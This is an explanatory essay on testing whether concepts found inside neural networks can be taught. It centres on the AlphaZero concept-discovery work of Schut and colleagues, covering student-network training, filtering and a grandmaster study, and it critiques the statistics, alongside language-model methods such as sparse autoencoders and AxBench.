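# Testing whether concepts found inside language models can be taught

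## What a teachability test asks

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. Much of it involves looking for concepts, which are patterns in a network's internal numbers that correspond to something meaningful, such as a landmark, a tone of voice or a plan in chess. Current methods find millions of candidates, far more than anyone can check by hand, and any one of them may be part of what the network has learned or an accident of the search. A teachability test is one way to check. Researchers use the candidate concept to choose lessons for a second learner, either another network or a person, and measure whether that learner then does better on new cases that require the concept.

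In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) made the teachability test precise in chess. They searched AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, for concepts that human players lack, and kept only those that a weaker network could learn from example positions. Most work on finding concepts, though, concerns language models.

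### Finding candidates

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and many researchers think that networks represent concepts as directions in that space. A concept vector is one such direction, taken to stand for one concept. The dot product $v \cdot z$ of the concept vector $v$ and the activations $z$ scores how strongly an input expresses the concept. It is computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Schut and colleagues call it a strong assumption that concepts are linear directions, and accept that they may miss concepts that a network stores in some other way.

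Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. One common way to find its vector is to contrast examples. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and for controlling models with them, had a language model write answers to everyday instructions that worked a given concept in. They set these beside ordinary answers with no such request behind them, 144 examples per concept in all, half of each sort. The simplest method in their comparison averages the activations over each pile and subtracts:

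$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \; - \; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Here $H^+$ holds the activations from texts with the bridge and $H^-$ those from texts without it. Whatever the two sets share, such as English grammar and the question-and-answer format, roughly cancels, and the remainder points towards the bridge. This method requires somebody to think of the bridge beforehand.

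A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into strengths $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training penalises both the error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the total strength of the active units, which pushes the autoencoder to use few units at a time. Each unit $i$, with its direction $d_i$, is a candidate concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The largest dictionary had about 34 million units, although some 65% of these never became active on a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer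 than 300 were active on any one token. One of its units responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The unit's strongest activations were essentially all on mentions of the bridge, and its weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist sights.

A sparse autoencoder is trained without concept labels. People, or another language model, label each unit afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore prefer to think of a sparse autoencoder as a set of probes whose labels are unknown. These passages are prototypes, inputs that strongly exemplify a concept, and a program can collect them by score alone, before anyone has labelled the unit. In the earlier version of the chess work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) took the top 2.5% of positions by dot product as prototypes of a concept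 that shows in a single position. They used a more elaborate rule for concepts that unfold over several moves.

### Why a concept should transfer

Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge", and a direction in activation space must meet both parts of that definition to count as a concept. Knowledge is information that helps to solve some task. In their example, somebody who knows what a beak is can use that knowledge to pick out birds. A unit is minimal, meaning it contains no irrelevant information.

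Testing a concept by transferring it to another learner follows fairly naturally from defining it as useful, self-contained information. If the information is useful, a learner who lacks it should do better at the task after getting it. If it is self-contained, it should still work in a different learner, without the rest of the original network. The chess paper presents this as one of several ways to apply its definition. The argument has a gap, because the student in the chess experiments never receives the vector. It receives examples that the vector selected, and it could learn something from them other than what the vector represents. For example, passages about the Golden Gate Bridge are nearly always also about San Francisco, so a student given those passages could learn about the city instead.

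For the bridge, a person can look at the prototypes and say what they have in common, which works well enough without a teachability test. Schut and colleagues were looking for concepts that a machine has and people do not. They draw two overlapping circles, $M$ for what machines know and $H$ for what humans know. The bridge lies in the overlap, and the concepts they want lie in $M - H$. Their standard illustration is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised the commentators and Lee himself. A concept in $M - H$ has no label to check against, and Schut and colleagues point out that any description in words will resemble ideas people already have, because the words were made for those ideas.

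A label that seems to fit can be worse than no label. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) applies the two circles to language models, using the example of the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI researchers found in 2017 and whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name was reasonable, but it can lead people to assume that the unit matches the human notion of sentiment, when the evidence showed only some overlap. Researchers who hope to find human-like ideas in a network are also easily satisfied. This is a position paper, and the point is more an argument than a finding.

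Some experimental evidence suggests that labels matter. Sparse autoencoders did badly in AxBench, which took their concepts from machine-written labels, and Wu and colleagues suspected that shallow labels were partly to blame. Jørgensen and Hansen then relabelled units from the same family of autoencoders by matching them to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. They also screened out units with little effect on output and tuned the strength for each unit separately. This gave them control over the model's output close to that of LoRA, a form of further training that needs little compute because it adjusts only small additions to the model's weights. Plain prompting still did better. Because of the screening and tuning, better labels explain only part of the improvement, and it is hard to say how much.

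### Measuring what the lessons add

The test has the same three phases whether the learner is a network or a grandmaster.

1. Measure how well the learner does on cases that call for the concept. It should do badly, or there is nothing to teach.
2. Teach it with prototypes, each shown with the teacher's answer.
3. Measure again, on prototypes that the learner has not seen.

The teacher is the model that holds the concept, and the student is whoever is to learn it. New cases in the last phase rule out memorising. They do not rule out a duller explanation, which is that a weak student improves after lessons of any kind from a strong teacher. Schut and colleagues therefore trained other copies of the student on positions drawn at random from AlphaZero's games, with AlphaZero's answers attached, and compared the two. That comparison can be put as a formula. For a concept $c$ and $n$ lessons,

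$$\text{gain}(c) = S_c(\text{student after } n \text{ concept lessons}) - S_c(\text{student after } n \text{ control lessons})$$

where $S_c$ is the score on held-out cases of $c$. The name for this quantity, concept-specific gain, is shorthand adopted here so that different experiments can be compared. The AlphaZero papers do not use it, and plot the learning curves side by side instead. An invented example shows why the second term matters. If a student gets 20% of the cases right at the start, 50% after control lessons and 65% after concept lessons, it has improved by 45 points, but the concept-specific gain is 15.

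The first phase is needed, even though the starting score does not appear in the formula, because the student may already know the concept. For example, nearly any language model in use today can tell whether a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge. It would score close to 100% after either set of lessons and show a gain of about zero, but this would not mean that the concept can't be taught. Finding a student that doesn't know the concept but is otherwise competent is easier in some domains than in others.

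The choice of test cases also matters. A student that has only learned to look for San Francisco will do well if the other passages are about cooking. Wu and colleagues had the same problem when testing detectors, so they added hard negatives, which are texts that use a word related to the concept in a different sense. A method that relies on surface vocabulary gets these wrong. A teachability test on text needs similar passages among its test cases, and preferably among its control lessons too.

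A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one, because the fault may lie with the lessons or the learner. The chess study draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best when guided through what is just beyond their ability to manage alone. This is one reason the study used world-class grandmasters rather than club players. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea, proposing that a language model should track what its user understands and teach accordingly, with the user's comprehension as the measure of success. On this view, teachability depends on the learner and the teaching method as well as the concept, so a single failure is weak evidence about the concept itself.

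### Four claims that are easy to run together

Papers in this area say that a model "has" or "knows" a concept, but can mean quite different things by it. At least four claims need separate evidence: that the concept is present in the model, that it affects what the model does, that a given learner already recognises it, and that a given learner can acquire it.

Evidence that a concept is present usually comes from probing, which means training a simple classifier to read the concept off the activations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered this way from a network trained without human games. But a network may contain information that does not affect its output. Templeton and colleagues make a related point about units that respond to deception, noting that representing lying is different from lying.

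To find out whether a concept affects behaviour, researchers can steer the model by adding a vector to its activations while it runs and watching what changes. Schut and colleagues did this in the 2023 version of their paper, using strategic themes that humans had already labelled. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along a theme's vector could raise its score on puzzles about that theme. AxBench has the clearest case of vectors that detect concepts well but steer poorly. Its linear probes had an average detection score of 0.940, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and colleagues steered with the same vectors, the average score was 0.098 out of 2. A different method reached 0.543 on the same concepts, so the low score probably means that a vector can be good for detecting a concept and nearly useless for producing it, rather than that the models made no use of the concepts.

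An effect on behaviour, in turn, does not mean that a learner will recognise the concept behind it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, came across an odd example. They had taught Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, a made-up word that produces single-sentence answers, and asked the model for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". When they then asked the unmodified model for "a lack answer", its replies shrank from 42.9 sentences on average to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate and larger model, went from a median of 37 sentences to 4. So the word works as a request for brevity in two models, and no English speaker would take it that way. (That last part is the authors' own judgement, in what they call an informal experiment. It seems safe.)

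Recognising a concept is also different from acquiring it. The bridge is one example, since a student that already knows a concept has nothing left to acquire. A less trivial example comes from the grandmasters in the 2023 study, where one concept involved playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle of this kind before the lessons but missed it in another afterwards, and the authors concluded that the player had not learned the concept. Two puzzles of unequal difficulty are weak evidence, but the authors also noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes after the lessons and then chose something else, perhaps out of loyalty to familiar strategies. These players saw the idea but were not ready to act on it, and the test gives credit only for acting.

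Experiments of this kind differ in who learns, from what material, and how success is measured. In chess, the student is a grandmaster or an earlier version of AlphaZero, the material is positions with AlphaZero's continuations, and the score is how often the student picks AlphaZero's move. A language model may learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Researchers may also freeze the model and train only the representation of one new word, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a chosen dataset. Some experiments give the student internal representations instead of examples. Others add explanations and score how well the student predicts the teacher's answers on new inputs. A concept such as flattery has no correct move to match, so another language model rates the replies, from 1 to 10 in the study by Hewitt,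 Tafjord and colleagues. The teaching method can determine the result. In that study, Gemma-3-4B learned most of the simple concepts through a trained word but fell far short when given ten examples in a prompt, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well with the prompt.

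## Training an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint on example positions

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search. For each position, the network produces a policy, which is a probability for each possible move, and a value, which is an estimate of how the game will turn out. The search uses both to explore sequences of moves, called lines, and spends most of its computation on the lines that look best. Schut and colleagues wanted to find the concepts behind whole plans, so they needed the search as well as the network. They compared the line that the search chose with lines that it had explored and rated lower, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that distinguished them.

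One of their positions shows the kind of plan they were looking for. White's queen and rooks are in position to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1, the first step in regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The idea unfolds over several moves, so it would probably not be visible from the board after just one.

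### Contrasting good lines with worse ones

Write $z_t^+$ for the activations of one layer at the $t$-th position along the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ for the activations at the same depth along an inferior line. If the chosen line works by building up some concept, a vector $v$ for that concept should score at least as high on the chosen line at every step. Among the vectors that meet this condition, the method looks for the one with the smallest L1 norm:

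$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Keeping it small tends to set most entries to exactly zero, so the vector uses only a few of the layer's numbers. The method does this to meet the requirement that a concept contain no irrelevant information. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at an answer that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

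Suppose a vector scores 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3 on three successive positions of the chosen line, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 on the inferior one. The vector meets the condition because each score on the chosen line is higher than the corresponding score on the inferior line. If the middle score on the inferior line were 1.0, the vector would fail, no matter how large the gap at the last position.

When a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. They discard pairs of lines with similar value estimates and visit counts, because the search results give no real reason to prefer one line. When a concept matters only to the side making the plan, they apply the constraint at every second position.

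A single inferior line leaves a great many vectors to choose from. The full method therefore adds inferior lines that branch off later:

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \;\ge\; v \cdot z_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

Here $j$ is the depth at which the inferior line branches off from the chosen one, and $\tilde{T}$ is generally $T - 5$, so that even the last branch has some length. The extra constraints reduce noise and make it less likely that one vector mixes several concepts.

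Even so, vectors of this kind are easy to find. The main layer searched has 16,384 numbers per position, and a search tree supplies perhaps a few dozen comparisons. With so many numbers to adjust and so few constraints, some vector will nearly always fit. (As printed, the problem also has a useless solution, since a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible norm. A working version has to exclude it, for instance by requiring a minimum gap between the two sides of each comparison.) Finding a vector is therefore hardly any evidence that AlphaZero uses a corresponding concept. Schut and colleagues warn that some or many of their vectors stand for familiar concepts or fit only a single position.

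Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), checks the method on concepts that people had already labelled. It compares vectors of different quality, judged by their accuracy on test positions. The better vectors also produced the largest improvement on strategic puzzles when she used them to steer AlphaZero. This suggests that the optimisation can recover a real concept when there is one to find, but it doesn't show how often it does so without labels.

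### Where the search for concepts began

Most positions in a chess game reveal little about advanced ideas, because any decent player finds the right move. In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues therefore compared two versions of AlphaZero from different points in its training, and kept positions from its games in which the two preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, which means that the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. Both were very strong, so their disagreements were likely to involve things learned late in training. The appendix gives the number of starting positions as 3,974.

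To choose which layers to search, they fed the network positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations spanned. This number is the rank, which they used as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. In layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into its policy and value parts, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy part, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. Two layers in between showed almost no difference, so they concentrated the search on layers 19 and 23.

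The differences are only about 5% and 3%, which is weak evidence. Schut and colleagues found that the raw board inputs had a very slightly higher rank for the human games than for AlphaZero's, 730 to 728. This counts against the explanation that AlphaZero's games simply contain more varied positions, although the rank of the inputs is a crude measure of variety in chess. Results from a different network also suggest looking in the later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from the deeper ones with only 50 to 65%.

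### Picking the lessons

A vector's concept is taught through its prototypes, which are example positions. The rule of taking the top 2.5% of positions by score applies only to concepts that show in a single position, and the authors used those concepts only to validate the method. The rule appears in the preprint but not in the main text of the version published in *PNAS*.

For multi-move concepts, the rule repeats the original optimisation constraint. The authors run AlphaZero's search on a new position, take the chosen line and an inferior one, and check whether

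$$v \cdot z_t^+ \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

holds for the vector they already have. If it does, the position is a prototype. They argue that the same concept then motivates the plan in each of the chosen positions.

That argument seems hasty, because a meaningless vector will also sometimes pass this check. If every step were an independent coin toss, a random vector would pass a ten-step check on about one position in a thousand. The preprint's appendix describes a set-up with 30,000 positions, so a random vector would have about 29 prototypes even though it represents no concept. The real number is probably much higher, because consecutive positions in a game are similar, so a vector that gets one step right will often get the next one right too.

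This makes the control lessons important. In the main text, they are random positions from AlphaZero's games, restricted to those with meaningful plans. According to the preprint's appendix, Schut and colleagues chose them using a random vector. If so, the control positions went through the same selection as the concept positions, but with a meaningless direction, which makes them a very close match. They used AlphaZero's games rather than human ones for the control because the play is better and the positions are more like those the student trained on.

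### Picking the student

The student has to understand chess without knowing the concept. Chess is too complex for a fresh network to learn from a small set of prototypes, so the authors use a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of AlphaZero from earlier in its training. To find a suitable one they measure how often its favourite move matches the teacher's on the concept's prototypes:

$$\text{overlap}(\pi_s, \pi_t) = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in X_{\text{test}}} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max \pi_s(x) = \arg\max \pi_t(x)\big]$$

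The symbols $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ are the student's and the teacher's policies, and the bracket equals 1 when their most probable moves coincide and 0 otherwise. The student is the latest checkpoint whose overlap is below 0.2, so it has had as much training as possible while still doing badly. With 200 test positions, it matches the teacher's move in fewer than 40.

In the results plotted in *PNAS*, the student is AlphaZero after 16,000 training iterations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes a period in which AlphaZero's opening play developed rapidly, around the same time as many human concepts became readable from its activations. Two checkpoints fairly close together could therefore be quite different students. When the overlap is low, the student might be missing the moves because it lacks the concept, or because it lacks something more basic that these positions happen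 to require, such as the ability to see a tactic three moves ahead.

### The training and the score

During a lesson the student sees a prototype and adjusts its weights to bring its policy closer to the teacher's. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, added up over the training prototypes:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid x) \,\log \frac{\pi_t(a \mid x)}{\pi_s(a \mid x)}$$

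The inner sum runs over the possible moves $a$. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical, and it grows fastest when the student gives low probability to a move that has high probability under the teacher's policy.

In an invented position with three moves, the teacher gives the moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.63. After some training, the student gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the divergence falls to about 0.03. The student's most probable move is now the same as the teacher's, so the position counts as correct.

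The student learns from the teacher's probability for every move, which includes how close the second-best move came. A human pupil who sees only AlphaZero's best line gets a different and in some ways thinner lesson. The student imitates probabilities that come from the teacher's network alone, without search, although the concept vector came from comparing lines in the search tree. The student is scored on matching a single move, so it could get credit for choosing the queen move to c1 without knowing how to continue.

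The researchers randomly split the prototypes into training and test sets. After each epoch (one pass through the lessons), they compute the overlap on the test set and compare it with the overlap for a student trained on the control positions.

### Four combinations

For each concept, one student trains on its prototypes and another trains on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Both are tested on unseen prototypes of the concept and on random positions from those games, which gives four learning curves per concept.

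When tested on the concept, students learned faster from concept prototypes than from random positions. Schut and colleagues also report that students who had studied a concept did better on the random positions than students who had studied random positions. They describe the improvement from studying random positions as significantly smaller on both tests.

The second finding is that the prototypes seem to be better training examples in general, not only for the concept. This is a little awkward, because prototypes that carried only a specific piece of knowledge should help on the concept and make little difference elsewhere, or even do some harm. The concept may be useful in many positions, presumably including some in random games, which would be good news for the method.

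But the choice of student suggests another explanation. The authors picked a checkpoint that disagrees with the teacher on more than 80% of the concept's prototypes, so training on most of them corrects a mistake. The selection rule doesn't ensure that the student is equally bad at the random positions. If it already finds the teacher's move in half of those, for example, it has much less to correct in that half and will learn less from the same number of positions. A fairer control would use positions on which the student initially disagrees with the teacher just as often.

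The authors also compared the lessons with ordinary training. For each concept they looked for the later checkpoint of AlphaZero that did as well on the concept's positions as the student did after 50 epochs. In the preprint, reaching that level through self-play takes 10,000 to 100,000 training iterations. The range in the *PNAS* version is 10,000 to 250,000. These are presumably counted from the student's own checkpoint, since the student in the published figure already had 16,000 iterations behind it. (The number of epochs is itself slightly uncertain. It is 50 in both main texts and 5 in the preprint's appendix.)

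The lessons were efficient in the sense that a short course on a small set of positions achieved what took self-play many thousands of iterations. But self-play has to discover good moves, while the student copies moves its teacher has already found. Self-play also improves all of AlphaZero's chess during those iterations, and the comparison counts only the positions that belong to one concept. The comparison still shows that the student made real progress, because AlphaZero normally needs a substantial stretch of training to reach the same score.

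### Turning the four scores into a gain

The *PNAS* article presents the results as normalised curves, so its text gives no raw percentages to subtract. Invented ones will do to show the calculation. Suppose that, after equally many lessons, students choose the teacher's move this often:

| Lessons | Tested on the concept | Tested on random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Concept prototypes | 60% | 45% |
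| Random positions | 35% | 38% |
| Difference | 25 points | 7 points |

The concept-specific gain is the difference in the first column of scores:

$$\text{gain}(c) = 60 - 35 = 25 \text{ points}$$

Both students started at the same score, say, 15%, so the starting score cancels out of this calculation. The choice of checkpoint can still inflate the gain, because a student picked for doing badly on the concept's positions may have more mistakes to correct in the concept lessons than in the control lessons.

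The second column shows how much of the gain might come from generally better lessons. Concept prototypes beat random positions by 7 points even on a test that has no particular connection with the concept. Subtracting this gives a stricter figure:

$$(60 - 35) - (45 - 38) = 18 \text{ points}$$

If the student taught with concept prototypes had scored 62% on the random positions instead of 45%, the concept-specific gain would still be 25 points. But the lessons would also have helped by 24 points on the random positions, leaving a difference of only 1 point. We would then conclude that the vector was useful for selecting good training positions, but we would have no sign that those positions shared a concept. Subtracting the whole second column is probably too harsh, because a broadly useful concept should also help on random positions. The stricter figure is best seen as a lower estimate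 and the plain gain as a higher one.

In a preprint appendix that compares related with unrelated concepts, Schut and colleagues do something close to this calculation by subtracting the control's score. They don't do this for the main results, so readers have to judge the gaps between the curves by eye.

### How far the design can take us

Testing the student on unseen prototypes rules out memorised answers, but it may not rule out answers learned from very similar positions. If the prototypes are split at random, positions from the same game or opening can end up in both the training and test sets. If the vector mostly picks out one pawn structure, the student could learn how AlphaZero plays that structure and do well on the test. Training on random positions would not teach this, so that control would not reveal the problem. Control positions with the same pawn structure but a different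 kind of plan would be more informative.

The control does deal with the objection that any lessons from a strong teacher would have done as well, since random ones helped less.

The score measures only how often the student chooses the teacher's favourite move, so it doesn't show whether the student became a better chess player. An equally good move and a move that loses at once both count as wrong. Two students could each match AlphaZero on 60% of the positions, with one playing sensible alternatives in the rest and the other giving away its queen. The natural way to measure playing strength would be to have the students play each other or the original checkpoint and compare their Elo ratings. Still, agreement with a teacher as strong as AlphaZero is probably a fair guide to quality on average, particularly where the right plan is unusual.

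The student is an earlier version of the teacher, with the same architecture and the same history up to the checkpoint. It may already have held partly formed versions of many of the concepts it was supposed to learn, so the lessons might have sped up a development that was going to happen anyway. Schut and colleagues had a sensible reason to choose a checkpoint, since it plays chess but lacks the skill in question, and such students are hard to find. But the definition of a concept as self-contained knowledge suggests that a concept should also work in a learner with a different history. A related student is the easiest case, and in language models a shared origin can strongly affect what a student picks up. A network with another architecture, trained separately to a similar level, would have made a harder test.

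### The two filters

The authors used the teachability test to decide which concepts to keep. They chose the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2, "resulting in 97.6% of the concepts being filtered out". This sentence is identical in the preprint and in *PNAS*.

It isn't clear at what stage the 97.6% of concepts were removed. Taken literally, the *PNAS* article says they were removed when the student was chosen, before any teaching. This could happen if the authors used one checkpoint for all concepts and dropped every concept on which it already agreed with the teacher at least a fifth of the time. The published figure shows a single 16,000-iteration student, which fits this reading. But the article then refers to the concepts that remain "after teachability-based filtering", as if 97.6% were the result of the whole test, including the lessons. The preprint's appendix doesn't settle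 the question.

If the number describes the whole test, about 39 of every 40 vectors the optimisation found were of no use to the student, and a method for finding concept vectors that lacks such a test will return mostly useless vectors. If it describes only the choice of student, most of the vectors failed because they stood for things an early AlphaZero could already do to some extent, and the number is almost no evidence of how many concepts can be taught. People sometimes assume the first reading, but the text does not justify it. The main text of the *PNAS* article also gives no minimum improvement for counting a concept as teachable.

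If the authors selected concepts by their scores on the test prototypes, curves drawn from those same prototypes will look somewhat better than they should, because some of the few vectors kept from the thousands screened will have scored well by luck. The usual remedy is to test on a third set of positions not used in the selection.

The second filter is for novelty, since a concept can be teachable and thoroughly familiar. For each layer the authors collect activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games, and use singular value decomposition to extract a set of basis vectors from each. These are directions from which one can rebuild the activations in that set. They then try to rebuild the concept vector $v$ from $k$ basis vectors of each kind, and compare the errors:

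$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h} \Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a} \Big\|^2$$

The basis vectors $u_i^h$ come from human games and the $u_i^a$ from AlphaZero's. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games provide the better basis vectors. Both sets have the same number of vectors, because the set with the higher rank would otherwise have an advantage. To pass, a concept needs a positive score at every tested value of $k$. With invented errors of 0.40 for human games and 0.35 for AlphaZero's at one value of $k$, and 0.20 and 0.22 at another, the scores are 0.05 and −0.02, so the concept fails.

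The second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that passed the first. Together, the two filters left about 1.7% of the original candidates. The published plot of novelty scores shows 120 concepts from layer 19, but no whole number out of 120 is 27.1%, so the percentage presumably covers layer 23 as well.

Passing the novelty filter is only limited evidence that a concept is new to human players. A concept passes if AlphaZero's games describe it consistently better than human games do, even if only slightly. The comparison may also favour AlphaZero, because the concept vectors came from positions in its games and from lines that it considered. The activations for both sets of games also come from AlphaZero's network, so the score measures which parts of the network's internal space human games tend to reach. This is only indirectly connected with what human players know. Grandmasters know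 many ideas that rarely appear in their games, for instance because the positions that call for them are risky or opponents avoid them.

The teachability filter selects vectors whose prototypes help a closely related network imitate AlphaZero on similar positions, and the novelty filter selects those that lie a little closer to AlphaZero's games than to human ones. This is a reasonable way to cut thousands of candidates down to a number that experts could examine by hand. But the claim by Schut and colleagues, in the abstract of their published paper, that the two filters "ensure that the discovered concepts are useful and meaningful" is too strong, because neither filter involves a human, and a strong player might recognise every idea in the surviving positions.

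## Teaching the concepts to people

People might not understand a vector even if it helps one version of AlphaZero imitate another. To test this, Schut and colleagues tried to teach thirteen of the concepts that passed their filters to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts that nobody else in the study saw. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with the lines that AlphaZero's search had chosen. In the third, they tried four new puzzles per concept. In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues allot two hours to the first phase, one to the second and two to the third. A player with three concepts had twelve puzzles per phase, which left about ten minutes to solve each puzzle and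 five minutes to study each solution.

The players saw positions and moves but no names or descriptions of the concepts. Chess coaches also train players with puzzles on a theme, but they usually know what the theme is.

### What the scores amount to

The preprint has only percentages, while the version in *PNAS* has the number of puzzles solved:

| Grandmaster | Before the lessons | After the lessons |
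|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, or 7 of 16 puzzles. The *PNAS* table gives 7 of 15 but still lists an improvement of 6 points, which is only correct for 16. One puzzle is apparently missing from the later count, but this hardly changes the total.

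All four players improved, and their combined score rose by 22 percentage points. Treating each puzzle as an independent trial gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 40 points, so the improvement could be very large or very small. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because the puzzles come in groups that share a player and a concept. The result also depends heavily on the first grandmaster, who accounts for five of the eleven extra puzzles solved. The other three players went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven.

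Schut and colleagues also analyse the results by concept. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They give a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but that standard error looks too small. The total gain was eleven puzzles, and the least scattered changes that fit these results are five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one and two losses of one. Even these would give a standard error of about 0.32. The square of 0.32 is about 0.10, so they may have left out a square root. With a standard error of 0.32 or more, the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven. It still passes the usual test of significance, but by a small margin.

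A sample of this size can support the modest claim that these players matched AlphaZero more often after the lessons than before. It can't show which concepts people can learn, because each concept was taught to only one player, who was tested on four puzzles before the lessons and four after. Schut and colleagues go further than this evidence when they write that most of the concepts "were learnable by humans", though their abstract calls the human study "preliminary" and they present the result as a proof of concept.

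### Two of the concepts

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before the lessons and two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster put it on the square e3, a sensible developing move. AlphaZero also puts the bishop on e3, but moves it to g5 first. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and the bishop then goes to e3. Each side has spent one extra move, but the pawn's advance leaves Black's king less well protected.

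The weakness matters a few moves later, when AlphaZero gives up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White gets no quick win in return and simply goes on developing pieces, but stands better because of the pawn on h6 and would be lost without it. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas.

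Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by moving pieces to better squares. They admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. To clarify the concept, they graphed how its vector relates to those of concepts people had already labelled. It was positively linked with space (the room a side's pieces have to move in) and with recapturing material. This clarifies the concept only a little, because many chess plans gain space.

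The improvement from none to two is also weaker evidence of learning than it sounds. A player who learned nothing and had a one-in-four chance of solving every puzzle would score zero out of four and then at least two out of four about 8% of the time. Across thirteen concepts, this would happen about once by chance.

The concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn is playing for space while behind in material, the total value of a side's pieces. A player who has fallen behind would normally try to win some material back, but AlphaZero used its moves to gain room for its remaining pieces. Schut and colleagues report no full score for this concept, so readers can judge only from one puzzle before the lessons and one after. To a non-player the two concepts sound rather similar, since both put a lasting positional advantage above the value of the pieces.

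### Whether the lessons caused the improvement

The authors divided the puzzles at random between the first and last phases. This is fair on average, but with only four puzzles in each phase, chance can easily make one phase easier than the other. Suppose a player can always solve four of a concept's eight puzzles and never the other four. A random split puts at least three of the easy ones in the final phase about 24% of the time, and the player then appears to gain two puzzles or more. The opposite split is just as likely, so the luck should cancel out over many concepts, but thirteen concepts is not very many.

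A bigger problem is that the main text describes no comparison group. No grandmaster studied random positions, which the control networks were trained on, or a concept other than the one tested. It is therefore unknown how much of the 22-point improvement was specific to the concepts taught.

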